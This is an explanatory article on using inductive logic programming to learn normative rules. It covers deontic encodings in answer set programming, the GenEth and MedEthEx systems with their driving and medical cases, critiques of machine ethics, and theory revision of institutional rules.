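# Inductive logic programming for learning normative rules

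## What does it mean to learn a norm as a logic program?

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. The user supplies background knowledge and examples, and the system searches for rules that, together with that knowledge, account for the examples. A person can read and correct these rules, unlike the numerical weights of a neural network, and an ILP system can often learn them from a handful of examples. A norm is a rule that makes an action or state obligatory, prohibited or permitted. To learn one, an ILP system starts from judgments about particular cases (this patient's refusal should stand, that download was a breach) and searches for a general rule that yields them.

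*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) credits Stephen Muggleton with founding the field in 1991. Researchers began applying it to norms in the mid-2000s. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a medical-ethics adviser trained on four dilemmas, and a later system, GenEth, extended the method to other domains. More recently, *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) learns rules from Italian criminal judgments, and *ALBI* (2026) pairs a language model that proposes rules with a logic engine that checks them.

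### Norms written as rules

A logic program consists of rules of the form "head holds if the body conditions hold". The sign `:-` stands for "if", a comma for "and", and capital letters for variables. Here is part of an invented library's code, where P is a person and B a book:

```
prohibited(P,B)  :- reference(B), not staff(P).
permitted(P,B)   :- not prohibited(P,B).
must_return(P,B) :- borrowed(P,B), due_today(B).
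violation(P,B)   :- takes_out(P,B), prohibited(P,B).
violation(P,B)   :- must_return(P,B), closing_time, not returned(P,B).
```

In English, the rules mean that only staff may take a reference book out of the building. The library permits anything it does not prohibit. A borrower must return a book on the day it is due. Two final rules define a violation as either doing something prohibited or leaving an obligation unmet at closing time.

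Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, usually takes one of these notions as basic and defines the others from it. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) starts from obligation. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, and an act is permitted if there is no obligation not to do it. Whether to write a norm as a prohibition or an obligation is therefore partly a matter of convenience. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) uses prohibitions for standing limits ("Don't empty the apple orchard") and obligations for tasks ("Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps").

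The second library rule gives only weak permission, which means that an act is permitted if no rule prohibits it. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) also uses strong permissions, which are exceptions to prohibitions and obligations. The staff's right to take away an atlas is a strong permission, written in the program as the condition `not staff(P)`.

Norms differ from most other constraints a programmer might write because they can be violated, as Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) point out in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*. Unlike something necessary, something obligatory may well not happen. Gupta and colleagues give the example of an unpaid parking fine. Some norms apply only after another norm has been violated. In a standard puzzle that Hatschka and colleagues encode, a cottage should have no fence, but if it has one, the fence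 should be white. A useful program therefore keeps `prohibited(ana,atlas)` and `takes_out(ana,atlas)` as separate facts that can both be true.

In *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011) model institutions as logic programs. Permissions and obligations are fluents, facts whose truth can change over time, and events start and end them, as in the event calculus. In their file-sharing example, downloading one block of a file ends an agent's permission to download another until the agent has shared something. A fixed part of the program generates a violation whenever an event occurs without permission or an obligation goes unfulfilled, so the learner doesn't have to discover what a violation is. It only has to find the rules that start and end the fluents and the rules that determine which events count as which.

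Philosophers have long worried about applying logic to norms, because logic deals with truth and an instruction such as "return the book" is neither true nor false. Gupta and colleagues quote the logician David Makinson on this problem and answer that a norm can act as a constraint on possible worlds, so that an obligation to do p admits only the worlds in which p holds. A simpler answer is enough for most systems that learn norms. The fact `prohibited(ana,atlas)` describes the library's code, and a description can be true or false even if the norm it describes cannot. A learned rule of this kind therefore describes what some code or judge requires, but does not establish whether anyone ought to obey.

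### The learning task

An ILP task consists of background knowledge B, examples E and a language bias M. B holds the facts, concepts and fixed rules that the learner takes as given. E divides into positive examples E⁺, which should come out true, and negative examples E⁻, which should not. M sets limits on which rules the learner may consider; write s(M) for all the rules within those limits. A solution is a hypothesis H, a set of rules, such that

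- H ⊆ s(M);
- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺ (H is *complete*);
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻ (H is *consistent*).

The sign ⊨ means "makes true", and a hypothesis *covers* an example if it and B together make that example true. Notation varies between papers. Corapi and colleagues put all the examples into one set of required properties, some of them negated, and Dovier and colleagues name the set of candidate rules directly in place of M.

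Back to the library. Suppose nobody has written down the rule about reference books, but the head librarian can judge cases. The background knowledge is:

```
person(ana).   person(cleo).   staff(cleo).
book(atlas).   book(novel).    reference(atlas).
```

The librarian judges that (1) Ana may not take out the atlas, (2) Ana may take out the novel, and (3) Cleo may take out the atlas. Case 1 is a positive example of `prohibited`; cases 2 and 3 are negative ones.

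The language bias comes as mode declarations, templates for what may appear in a learned rule:

```
modeh(prohibited(+person,+book)).
modeb(1, reference(+book)).
modeb(1, staff(+person)).
```

A `modeh` line gives an allowed head and a `modeb` line an allowed body condition. The number caps how often the condition may occur in one rule. A plus sign marks a slot for a variable that the rule has already introduced; other marks call for a new variable or for a constant, such as a particular person's name. Suppose too that either condition may stand under `not`. Each of the two can then be absent, plain or negated, which makes nine possible rules. (The system also adds `person(P)` and `book(B)` to every body, to fix what the variables range over. The table leaves these out.)

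| Body of the rule | Cases in which it prohibits |
|---|---|
| no conditions | 1, 2, 3 |
| `reference(B)` | 1, 3 |
| `not reference(B)` | 2 |
| `staff(P)` | 3 |
| `not staff(P)` | 1, 2 |
| `reference(B), staff(P)` | 3 |
| `reference(B), not staff(P)` | 1 |
| `not reference(B), staff(P)` | none |
| `not reference(B), not staff(P)` | 2 |

The learner needs case 1 without cases 2 and 3, and only the seventh rule delivers that:

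```
prohibited(P,B) :- reference(B), not staff(P).
```

But a hypothesis can contain several rules, so nine rules make 2⁹ = 512 hypotheses, two of which fit the cases. One contains only the seventh rule. The other adds the eighth, which would bar staff from borrowing ordinary novels. None of the three cases contradicts this implausible rule, because none involves a staff member with a novel. Preferring shorter hypotheses would eliminate the second hypothesis, as would a fourth case in which the librarian allows Cleo to borrow the novel.

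Practical systems avoid checking every combination. Cropper and Dumančić describe top-down learners, which start with a rule that is too general (the first row of the table) and add conditions until it no longer covers the negative examples, and bottom-up learners, which start with a rule that is too specific and make it more general. More recent learners restate the whole search as a logic problem and give it to an off-the-shelf solver. Corapi and colleagues use a learner of this kind.

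The mode declarations deserve more scrutiny than they usually get, because whoever writes them settles a good part of what the institution's rules can be before any learning starts. If they leave out `staff`, no amount of data will produce the right rule. If they admit constants, the learner can fit the three cases by recording that Ana may not take out the atlas, which is true but no help with other cases. Permissive declarations can also produce a very large number of candidate rules. For two articles of the Italian Criminal Code, on beatings and personal injury, Dovier and colleagues first listed 21 candidates by hand; when they used mode declarations to generate them, they got 93,996. Corapi and colleagues call the choice of declarations crucial and leave it to the designer.

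### Exceptions, and why plain Horn clauses struggle

The library example depends on the word `not`, which stands for negation as failure. `not staff(ana)` is true when the program cannot derive `staff(ana)`. Without `not`, the rules are definite clauses, the basic kind of Horn clause, and only four rows of the table remain. The only two of those rules that cover case 1, the one with no conditions and the one with `reference(B)`, also cover Cleo in case 3, so no combination of the four works. Cropper and Dumančić make the same point with birds, which fly unless they are penguins.

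One can patch this by adding a positive concept, say `visitor(ana)`, to the background knowledge, but then someone has to keep a list of visitors. A more serious problem is that definite clauses are monotonic, meaning that new facts never cancel an old conclusion. If the library hires Ana, adding `staff(ana)` is enough to lift the prohibition under the learned rule, but under the patched rule it remains until someone also removes Ana from the list of visitors.

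Norms are almost always defaults, rules that hold until an exception defeats them. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, treat this as the common understanding of ethical rules. Many legal rules work the same way. In the encoding by Dovier and colleagues, theft involving force against the object is snatch theft *unless* there was also violence against the person, which makes it robbery.

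MedEthEx could learn ethical rules as Horn clauses because its background vocabulary was numerical. Its clauses limit how far one action may fall behind the other on each duty, so a strong enough duty favoring the other action blocks a clause, much as an exception would. This works when someone can score the considerations in advance, but it is a much less natural way to express an exception such as "except staff".

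Negation as failure has its own drawback, because it treats anything the program cannot prove as false. A newly hired librarian whose contract has not reached the database counts as non-staff and is judged to have broken the rule on the first morning. Answer set programming, the form of logic programming introduced below, also offers strong negation, written `-staff(P)`, which holds only if the program can prove that P is not staff. Gupta and colleagues explain that when nothing is known either way, `not staff(P)` is true and `-staff(P)` is false. The choice between the two depends on who should bear the burden of proof, and the designer makes it when writing the language bias.

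When rules contain `not`, defining what a program makes true takes some care. Answer set programming (ASP) does it by guess and check. We guess a set of facts, delete every rule instance with a condition `not A` where A is in the guess, and erase the remaining `not` conditions, since the guess satisfies them. We then derive everything that follows from what is left. If the result is exactly the guess, the guess is an answer set. In the library example, suppose we guess the background facts plus `prohibited(ana,atlas)`. The learned rule's instances about Cleo are deleted because `staff(cleo)` is in the guess. Its instances about Ana lose their `not` condition, and the only fact that follows from them is `prohibited(ana,atlas)`. The result matches the guess, so the guess is an answer set.

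Prolog, the classic logic programming language, has negation as failure too, so exceptions alone do not force anyone to use ASP. The difference shows when rules depend on each other's failure. Say the library has one study room:

```
has_room(ana) :- not has_room(ben).
has_room(ben) :- not has_room(ana).
```

When a room can be allotted in two ways, a Prolog query about it can loop forever, while answer set programming (ASP) returns two answer sets, one for each allotment. ASP also allows constraints, which rule out combinations of facts, and choice rules, which leave an option open. Law, Russo and Broda recall in *Logic-based Learning of Answer Set Programs* that inductive logic programming dealt mostly with definite clauses for a long time. The extension to full ASP is more recent.

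When a program has several answer sets, "accounts for the examples" is ambiguous. Cautious learning requires every answer set to agree with the examples, while brave learning requires only one to. Law and colleagues show that brave learning can never find a constraint and that cautious learning is sometimes too strict. Cautious learning could not accept "Ana has the room" as an example of a fair outcome when Ben might equally have had it. Their system, ILASP, combines the two. Dovier and colleagues use it to require that each positive example fit at least one answer set and that no answer set match a negative example. Corapi and colleagues use a cautious definition, but when their record of events is complete, the program has exactly one answer set, so cautious and brave learning are equivalent.

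### Where the examples come from

The librarian's verdicts were convenient. Real systems get their examples in quite different forms, and each form builds in assumptions.

MedEthEx learns from pairs of actions that ethicists have ranked. In one case, a patient refuses, on long-standing religious grounds, an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, and the doctor can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The ethicists say the doctor should accept, so `supersedes(accept, try_again)` is a positive example, and swapping the two actions gives a negative one. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the system can learn only as far as experts agree. Someone must also have scored both actions on every duty, so a large part of the moral work, such as deciding that this refusal is fully autonomous, comes before the learning. A comparison is also weaker than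 a norm, since the better of two actions may still be one that nobody should take.

Corapi and colleagues work from scenarios with a required outcome, which they call use cases. A use case consists of a trace, which is a time-ordered record of events, and a statement of what the rules should conclude from it, for instance that Alice's last download is a violation and the earlier ones are not. Court judgments can be represented in a similar way. Dovier and colleagues encode the facts of a case as context and list what the verdict must include and exclude. The designer has to know the right result before knowing the rule, as people who draft regulations often do, but doesn't have to compare options or score duties. If the designer forgets to specify an outcome, the learner may get it wrong without being penalized.

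The third source is unlabelled behaviour. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) uses planning methods rather than ILP, but it is unusually explicit about the assumptions behind such learning. Its program infers an agent's goal, generates other plans that would reach it, and compares them with the observed plans. A step that appears in every observed plan is a candidate obligation. A step that was available but that everyone avoided is a candidate prohibition. For example, if travellers could change planes in London but never do, a norm may forbid it. The observer must know the agents' possible plans and the ordinary costs and rewards of the environment. Otherwise, it can't tell a road that agents avoid because of potholes from one that is forbidden. The basic version also assumes that nobody ever breaks a norm, though the paper describes an extension that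 drops this assumption.

Behaviour alone can show a regularity but not an obligation. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) repeats an example from animal research in which every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source, though no norm requires it. Anagnou and Salge count a regularity as normative only if the community maintains it by rewarding those who conform or penalising those who don't. Their test is to remove the members' means of affecting one another and see whether the pattern disappears. If it persists, it may still be normative, provided the same community enforced it earlier. A learner with only a log of past behaviour cannot run this test.

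A learner can use a log that includes reactions. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) separates descriptive norms, what people do, from injunctive norms, what they ought to do, and uses the example of a child learning both kinds of norm about sharing. Seeing a sister share a toy is evidence of the descriptive norm, and their mother's praise is evidence of the injunctive one. If the library's records show only that no visitor has ever left with the atlas, they fit `prohibited(P,B)`, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that visitors leave it behind because it weighs ten kilos.

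## How does GenEth derive an ethical principle from judged cases?

GenEth grew out of an attempt by the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson to fill a gap in W. D. Ross's moral theory. Ross argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties, including keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. Each is a *prima facie* duty, meaning that it binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. But Ross offered only intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a given conflict, and Anderson and colleagues object that this would let people rationalize whatever they felt like doing. They instead collect conflicts on which ethicists already agree and use an ILP system to find a rule that yields the agreed verdicts.

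### From MedEthEx to GenEth

The Andersons began with utilitarianism, which needs no such rule. Their program Jeremy takes estimates of how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person and how likely that is. It multiplies each amount by its likelihood, adds the results for each action and recommends the action with the highest total. The program worked, but they gave up the theory because such a sum can favor killing one person to save several.

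MedEthEx instead uses three duties: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. It handles only dilemmas like the antibiotic case, where the choice is whether to accept a competent adult's refusal or try again. An ethicist scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. Only 18 combinations can arise, because the treatment would prevent no, some or severe harm; it would improve the patient's life not at all, somewhat or greatly; and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not.

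The system learned from four of the 18. In the table, each number is the better action's score minus the other action's score.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Better action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Relief from the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumors | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
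| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, out of denial | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, out of depression | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

MedEthEx learned four clauses from these cases. One action is preferable to the other if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause.

| Minimum differences | Combinations that the clause adds |
|---|---|
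| autonomy 3 | 9: accept any fully autonomous refusal |
| nonmaleficence −1, beneficence −3, autonomy −1 | 2: accept a less autonomous refusal if no harm and little or no benefit is at stake |
| nonmaleficence 1, autonomy −2 | 6: try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient faces harm |
| beneficence 3, autonomy −2 | 1: try again if the patient faces no harm but would lose a large benefit |

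So four judgments are enough to produce an answer in all 18 combinations, though the other 14 answers are not necessarily right. Anderson and colleagues admit that the region covered by a clause can be "somewhat speculative", since the learner treats a case as belonging there until someone produces a counterexample. They see this as a version of John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and particular judgments to fit each other.

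EthEl extended the method from giving advice to choosing actions. Brown (2012), summarizing the Andersons' 2007 article on the project, describes an eldercare system that decides when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to contact an overseer. The Andersons later ran it on Nao, a small humanoid robot. On its web page *EthEl*, Franz, the company that sells the Lisp software used for GenEth, calls it the first robot programmed with an ethical principle. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) describe later versions in simulation and on a physical robot.

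In MedEthEx, the designers fixed the duties and their scales in advance. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a system that builds the duties and scales in dialogue with an ethicist, so it can start on a new domain without a preset list of what matters there. A longer journal version, *GenEth* (2018), keeps the use of ILP and the test against ethicists' answers.

### Features, duties and principles

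GenEth describes actions by their *features*. A feature is anything ethically relevant about an action, such as the harm it does, together with an integer for how strongly it is present (positive) or absent (negative). Each feature gives rise to a *duty* to maximize or minimize it. The duty's degree equals the feature's degree, with the sign reversed if the duty is to minimize. GenEth represents an *action* as a list of duty degrees. The list omits probability and timing because Anderson and Anderson leave it to other parts of the machine to work out what values an action has at a given moment.

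A *duty differential*, written Δd, is the degree to which one action satisfies duty d minus the degree to which the other does. A *case* compares two actions and consists of one differential for each duty. A *principle* is a condition p(a₁, a₂) that is true when action a₁ is ethically preferable to action a₂. It always has this form:

```
p(a₁,a₂) ←  (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁  ∧  …  ∧  Δdₘ ≥ v₁,ₘ)
         ∨  …
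         ∨  (Δd₁ ≥ vₙ,₁  ∧  …  ∧  Δdₘ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)
```

The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". There are m duties. Each of the n bracketed lines is a disjunct, and each v is the minimum value a differential can have for its disjunct to hold. a₁ is preferable if at least one disjunct is true.

Because the formula has only lower bounds, an action can never lose its preferred status by doing better on some duty. This is a reasonable assumption about duties, but GenEth could not learn otherwise from any set of cases.

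A machine with more than two options can sort them by using the principle to compare two at a time, then carry out the top-ranked one. Anderson and Anderson treat this order as transitive, but when the training cases don't cover a conflict between duties, two actions can each be preferable to the other under the principle.

### Learning from six driving cases

The worked example is a car that can take control from its driver. Its five duties are to maximize collision prevention, staying in lane, respect for the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and prevention of imminent harm to people. The lists below follow this order.

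| Case | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Better action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of the lane for no visible reason | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | take | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. Driver speeds to get a passenger to a hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
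| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale, with a vehicle close behind | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | take | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no visible reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | take | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. Driver fails to brake for a person ahead | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | take | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

These are the positive cases. As in MedEthEx, each negative case is made by swapping the two actions, which here reverses every sign. If leaving the driver in control is preferable with differences of (0, 0, 2, 0, 0), then the principle must not classify taking control as preferable at (0, 0, −2, 0, 0).

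GenEth learns top-down. When the ethicist enters the case of the clear lane, there are only three features, each with degrees from −1 to 1, so differentials range from −2 to 2. GenEth first sets every lower bound to −2, which covers every case, including the negative case (0, 0, −2). It then raises the bounds until they exclude the negative case. Raising the bound on autonomy to −1 is enough, so the first principle is Δautonomy ≥ −1.

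The weaving driver adds the positive case (0, 2, −2) and the negative case (0, −2, 2). GenEth starts again from the lowest bounds. To exclude both negative cases, the disjunct has to require Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1. But this also excludes the weaving driver's positive case, which has an autonomy differential of −2. When raising the bounds excludes a positive case, GenEth adds a new disjunct at the lowest bounds and raises them until the disjunct covers at least one of the missing positive cases and no negative ones. The new disjunct becomes Δlane ≥ 1, because a bound of 0 would still cover the negative version of the clear-lane case, which has a lane differential of exactly 0.

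The trip to the hospital introduces two new features, the speed limit and imminent harm, but the existing principle already gives the right answer. According to the paper, GenEth infers a duty to maximize a feature when the feature is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, and a duty to minimize it in the opposite situation. Taken literally, this rule would produce a duty to speed, because the better action in the hospital trip breaks the speed limit. The walk-through instead has a duty to maximize staying within the limit, so presumably the ethicist decides whether a feature should be maximized or minimized.

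The principle first fails on the hay bale case. The ethicist needs a wider scale for collisions and harm, from −2 to 2, so their differentials now range from −4 to 4. Leaving the driver to brake, with differentials (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), is the wrong choice, but it satisfies Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1. The relearned disjunct therefore also requires Δharm ≥ −3, where Δharm is the differential on *preventing* harm. A third disjunct, Δcollision ≥ 1, covers the positive case.

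After all six cases GenEth arrives at five disjuncts. The right-hand column comes from checking each case's differentials against each line.

| Disjunct, in the order printed | Cases covered |
|---|---|
| 1. Δlane ≥ 1 | 2 |
| 2. Δcollision ≥ 1 | 4 |
| 3. Δharm ≥ 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 4. Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1 | 5 |
| 5. Δlane ≥ −1, Δautonomy ≥ −1, Δspeed ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −1 | 1 |

None of the six negative cases satisfies any of the disjuncts, so the principle is complete and consistent. Anderson and Anderson assign case 1 to disjunct 4 and case 5 to disjunct 5, following a graph that the program draws. The differentials rule this out under the printed order, so the program most likely lists the last two disjuncts in reverse. Anderson and Anderson also link the hay bale only to the collision disjunct, although the harm disjunct covers it too.

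The lower bound in the fourth disjunct creates an exception. The car should stop a driver from speeding unless doing so sets back the prevention of harm by more than 1. This limit comes from the hospital trip, where taking control gains 2 on the speed limit but loses 2 on preventing harm. Anderson and Anderson summarize the result as preventing speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. They do not claim that six cases cover everything an assisted-driving system should do, and the program can suggest what kind of case to add next.

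### When two verdicts clash

Suppose an ethicist wants the car to take over from a driver far above the speed limit but not from one slightly above it, and rates both drivers' speeding at degree 1. The differentials for taking control are then (0, 0, −2, 2, 0) in both situations. Since taking control is right only in the first, the same list is both a positive and a negative case, and no choice of lower bounds can cover one without covering the other.

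GenEth detects such contradictions and prompts the user to resolve them. Anderson and Anderson reason that, unless one of the two verdicts was mistaken, the situations must differ in some way that the numbers leave out. Either one situation has a feature that the other lacks, or both have the feature to different degrees and the scale is too coarse to show it. A finer scale would distinguish the two speeders by giving the reckless one degree 2, as case 5 does. The hospital trip needs a new feature, a duty to prevent harm, because without it the trip would look like any other speeding.

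In this way, the ethicist's verdicts determine how detailed the vocabulary becomes. None of the six driving cases involves a driver who speeds only slightly, and if such a driver scores 1, the learned principle has the car take over. An ethicist who disagreed would enter the case, and GenEth could accommodate it by raising the bound on speed. However, the procedure relies heavily on the ethicist's good faith. Someone determined to keep two ill-considered verdicts can always invent a feature that separates the cases, and GenEth cannot distinguish an invented difference from a real one.

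### The Ethical Turing Test

According to Brown, the Andersons earlier planned to judge such systems with a comparative test. An evaluator would look at pairs of decisions, one from a human and one from a machine, and the machine would pass unless the evaluator picked it as the less moral one significantly more often than the human. For GenEth, the Andersons instead ask whether ethicists would give the same answers as the system.

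Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment (the MedEthEx dilemma), search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's. The project's own ethicist, one of the five, agreed with the system on every question. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21 questions, or 95 of 112 (about 85%).

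Anderson and Anderson also point out that a majority agreed with the system on every question, which they take as evidence of a consensus. But the majority sometimes depends on the project's ethicist. All five panel members agreed with the system on 17 questions. The 17 dissenting answers fall on the other 11, with at most two on any question, so six questions must have two dissenters each and five must have one. Without the project's ethicist, the panel splits two against two on those six questions, about a fifth of the test.

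About 60% of the questions repeat training cases. A complete and consistent principle reproduces its training verdicts, so these questions cannot reveal poor generalization, but they do show whether outside ethicists share the project's initial judgments. Only the remaining questions, about 11, test whether a principle extends to new situations. Two of them concern driving, one with a driver slightly over the speed limit and the other with a hay bale and no mention of a vehicle behind. If each question offers just the two actions in the dilemma, guessing would produce about 50% agreement, well below the overall 85%. However, the test is small, with four outside ethicists, and the overall figure combines repeated and new questions.

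Anderson and Anderson expect agreement to rise if they reword the questions to emphasize the ethical features more, and it probably would. But an ethicist who reads a question built around the coded features is less likely to notice something the coding left out, and such omissions are one of the main ways a system like this can go wrong.

### Why inductive logic programming?

The obvious alternative is to give each duty a weight and add up. Anderson and Anderson report having proved that linear weights cannot capture how duties interact, and the four MedEthEx cases are enough to show it. Let n, b and a be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and count an action as preferable when its weighted differentials add up to more than zero. The cases then require:

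- 3a > 4n + 4b (the antibiotic);
- a > b (the virus);
- n + b > a (the chemotherapy);
- 2b > a (the surgery).

The requirements for the antibiotic and the chemotherapy together give 3a > 4(n + b) > 4a, which is possible only if a is negative. Respecting a patient's autonomy would then count against an action, which is absurd. A negative a also fails because the virus case would make b more negative than a, so 2b could not be greater than a.

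This argument depends on the scoring. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 2 for nonmaleficence, 1 for beneficence and 1.5 for autonomy would give the same verdict as the learned principle in all 18 combinations. The weights failed because the original scale puts full autonomy only one point above partial autonomy. Lower bounds are less sensitive to the scoring because, for each duty, they depend only on which differentials are larger, not on how much larger. This is an advantage when nobody knows how many points to assign to a religious conviction.

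Support vector machines, a standard statistical method for sorting examples into classes, can handle non-linear patterns, but the Andersons object that the resulting models explain almost nothing. Some techniques extract rules from these models, but the rules may overlap or leave gaps, or the technique may require setting aside some training cases, and agreed ethical cases are scarce. With GenEth, a designer who wants to know why the car took over from a speeding driver can find the disjunct that applied and the case that produced it.

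Decision trees are harder to dismiss as an alternative, because people can read them too. Anderson and Anderson report that a tree learned from the six driving cases yields a rule that is less clear than GenEth's principle and covers fewer cases outside the training set. Their point about clarity is fair, but wider coverage is a doubtful advantage. GenEth deliberately keeps its principles as general as the negative cases allow, and an ethicist might decide some of the extra cases differently.

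GenEth also uses very little of what ILP can do. The library rule in the previous section related people to books, whereas a GenEth principle only compares numbers in a fixed list of duties. Anderson and Anderson accept this description and argue that representing ethical preferences requires nothing more expressive, especially since the list can grow as new cases are added.

### Should machines act only where ethicists agree?

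GenEth needs verdicts to learn from. Anderson and Anderson hold that ethicists agree about many particular cases and are likely to agree about most of what autonomous machines will do. They think people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. They also hold that machines should not make the decision when ethicists genuinely disagree. In those cases, GenEth can still show whether the parties disagree because they see different features, assign different degrees or weigh the duties differently.

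The Andersons offer less evidence of consensus than their premise requires. The verdicts behind MedEthEx came from a book by two bioethicists and from the project's ethicist, and in the driving example a single ethicist supplies the features and degrees. The Ethical Turing Test is the best check on whether others agree, and the outside ethicists who took part split evenly on six questions. They disagreed most about refused treatment, the domain where the Andersons' work began. The Andersons respond that this is a sensitive area in which a machine is less likely to act alone, and that agreement was clearer in the other three domains.

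Some critics think the project lacks a foundation. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that a machine could reason better than people about morality only if there were a standard of moral truth to judge it by, and that every account of how we might know such truths faces serious objections. Their example is a car that drives off a cliff, killing its one passenger, to save five people in another car, which not everyone would call correct. They also cite the philosopher Ryan Tonkens, who considers the project moot because people will never all agree on an ethical theory to program into a machine.

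The Andersons have a decent answer to Tonkens, because GenEth needs agreement about cases, not theories. Its format is also fairly neutral, since a utilitarian could use it with a single feature, net good. They reply directly to van Wynsberghe and Robbins in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), a paper in which each contributor writes separately. They recommend keeping humans in the loop where the ethics is not agreed upon, and they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its unethical behavior. They concede the cliff example and defend the rest. However, they offer expert agreement instead of a standard of moral truth, and experts can agree on a wrong judgment.

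Keeping humans in the loop is also not always possible, for example when a car is at the edge of a cliff and there is no time to consult anyone. Ben Byford, another contributor to the same paper, observes that in many domains, including driving, people cannot react fast enough to make a considered decision.

Susan Anderson has since changed her position. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview, she recalls that until recently the Andersons wanted to keep machines out of life-and-death decisions because such decisions are controversial. She now makes an exception for driverless cars, since replacing human drivers would mean fewer deaths overall. To win acceptance for the cars, she would let the public help decide what the cars should do when someone may die, and adopt the majority's view, probably society by society. She considers this consistent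 with leaving such decisions to humans, who would still choose the rules and be responsible for the results. However, her proposal abandons the condition that machines act only where ethicists agree, since it covers some of the decisions on which they agree least.

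## How can the rules of an institution be repaired from examples of what should happen?

GenEth learns a principle without any starting rules, but most institutions already have rules, and their designers more often need to add a missing exception or correct a wrong condition. In the method of Corapi and colleagues, the designer writes a use case that serves as a test, consisting of a trace and its required outcome. If the current rules give a different outcome, an ILP system searches for the smallest change to them that gives the required one. Changing existing rules as little as possible to fit examples is called *theory revision*.

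### An institution as a logic program

Corapi and colleagues adopt a model of institutions from earlier work by Owen Cliffe and others. The model has two kinds of events. Exogenous events happen in the outside world, such as someone carrying a book through the library gate. Institutional events, such as a loan, exist only because of the rules. The rules connect the two kinds by making one event *count as* another. Li (2014), in *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions*, gives the example of a shooting, which may count as a murder under an institution's rules.

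The state of the institution at any moment is the set of fluents that are true at that moment. Some fluents record ordinary facts, such as who has which book. The others are normative:

- A *permission*, `perm(e)`, means that event e can occur without a violation. The model has no separate prohibitions, so an event is prohibited whenever its permission is absent.
- A *power*, `pow(e)`, means that e can take effect in the institution.
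- An *obligation*, `obl(e,d,v)`, means that e must occur before d, or else violation v occurs.

Someone can have the power to do something without having permission to do it. If a library clerk waives a friend's fine against the rules, the fine is cancelled, but the clerk has committed a violation. A visitor who announces that the fine is waived has no power to waive it, so the fine still stands.

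De Vos (2025), in *Evolving Normative Systems*, a workshop talk, illustrates a counts-as rule with a sale. In slightly shortened form, with S for the seller, B for the buyer and I for a moment in time, it is:

```
occurred(intSale(S,B),I) :-
    occurred(sale(S,B),I),
    holdsat(hasGood(S),I), holdsat(hasMoney(B),I),
    holdsat(pow(intSale(S,B)),I).
```

The exogenous event `sale` counts as the institutional event `intSale` if the seller has the goods, the buyer has the money and the institution gives them the power to make a sale. Another rule in the same example starts a contract as soon as `sale` occurs, whether or not the seller has any goods. This may be deliberate, but a designer could easily write such a rule by accident and might not notice until a seller with no goods had a valid contract.

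Formally, an institution is a tuple ⟨E, F, C, G, I⟩. E is the set of events, F the set of fluents, and I (here not a moment in time) the set of fluents that are true at the start. The generation relation G takes an event and the conditions on the current state and returns the events that it counts as. The consequence relation C takes the same inputs and returns the fluents that the event starts and those that it ends. Each exogenous event then moves the institution to its next state in three steps:

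1. Apply G repeatedly to find every institutional event that follows from the exogenous one.
2. Add a violation for each event that occurred without permission and for each obligation that went unfulfilled.
3. Apply C to all of these events, including the violations, and update the fluents. Any fluent that no rule starts or ends keeps its value.

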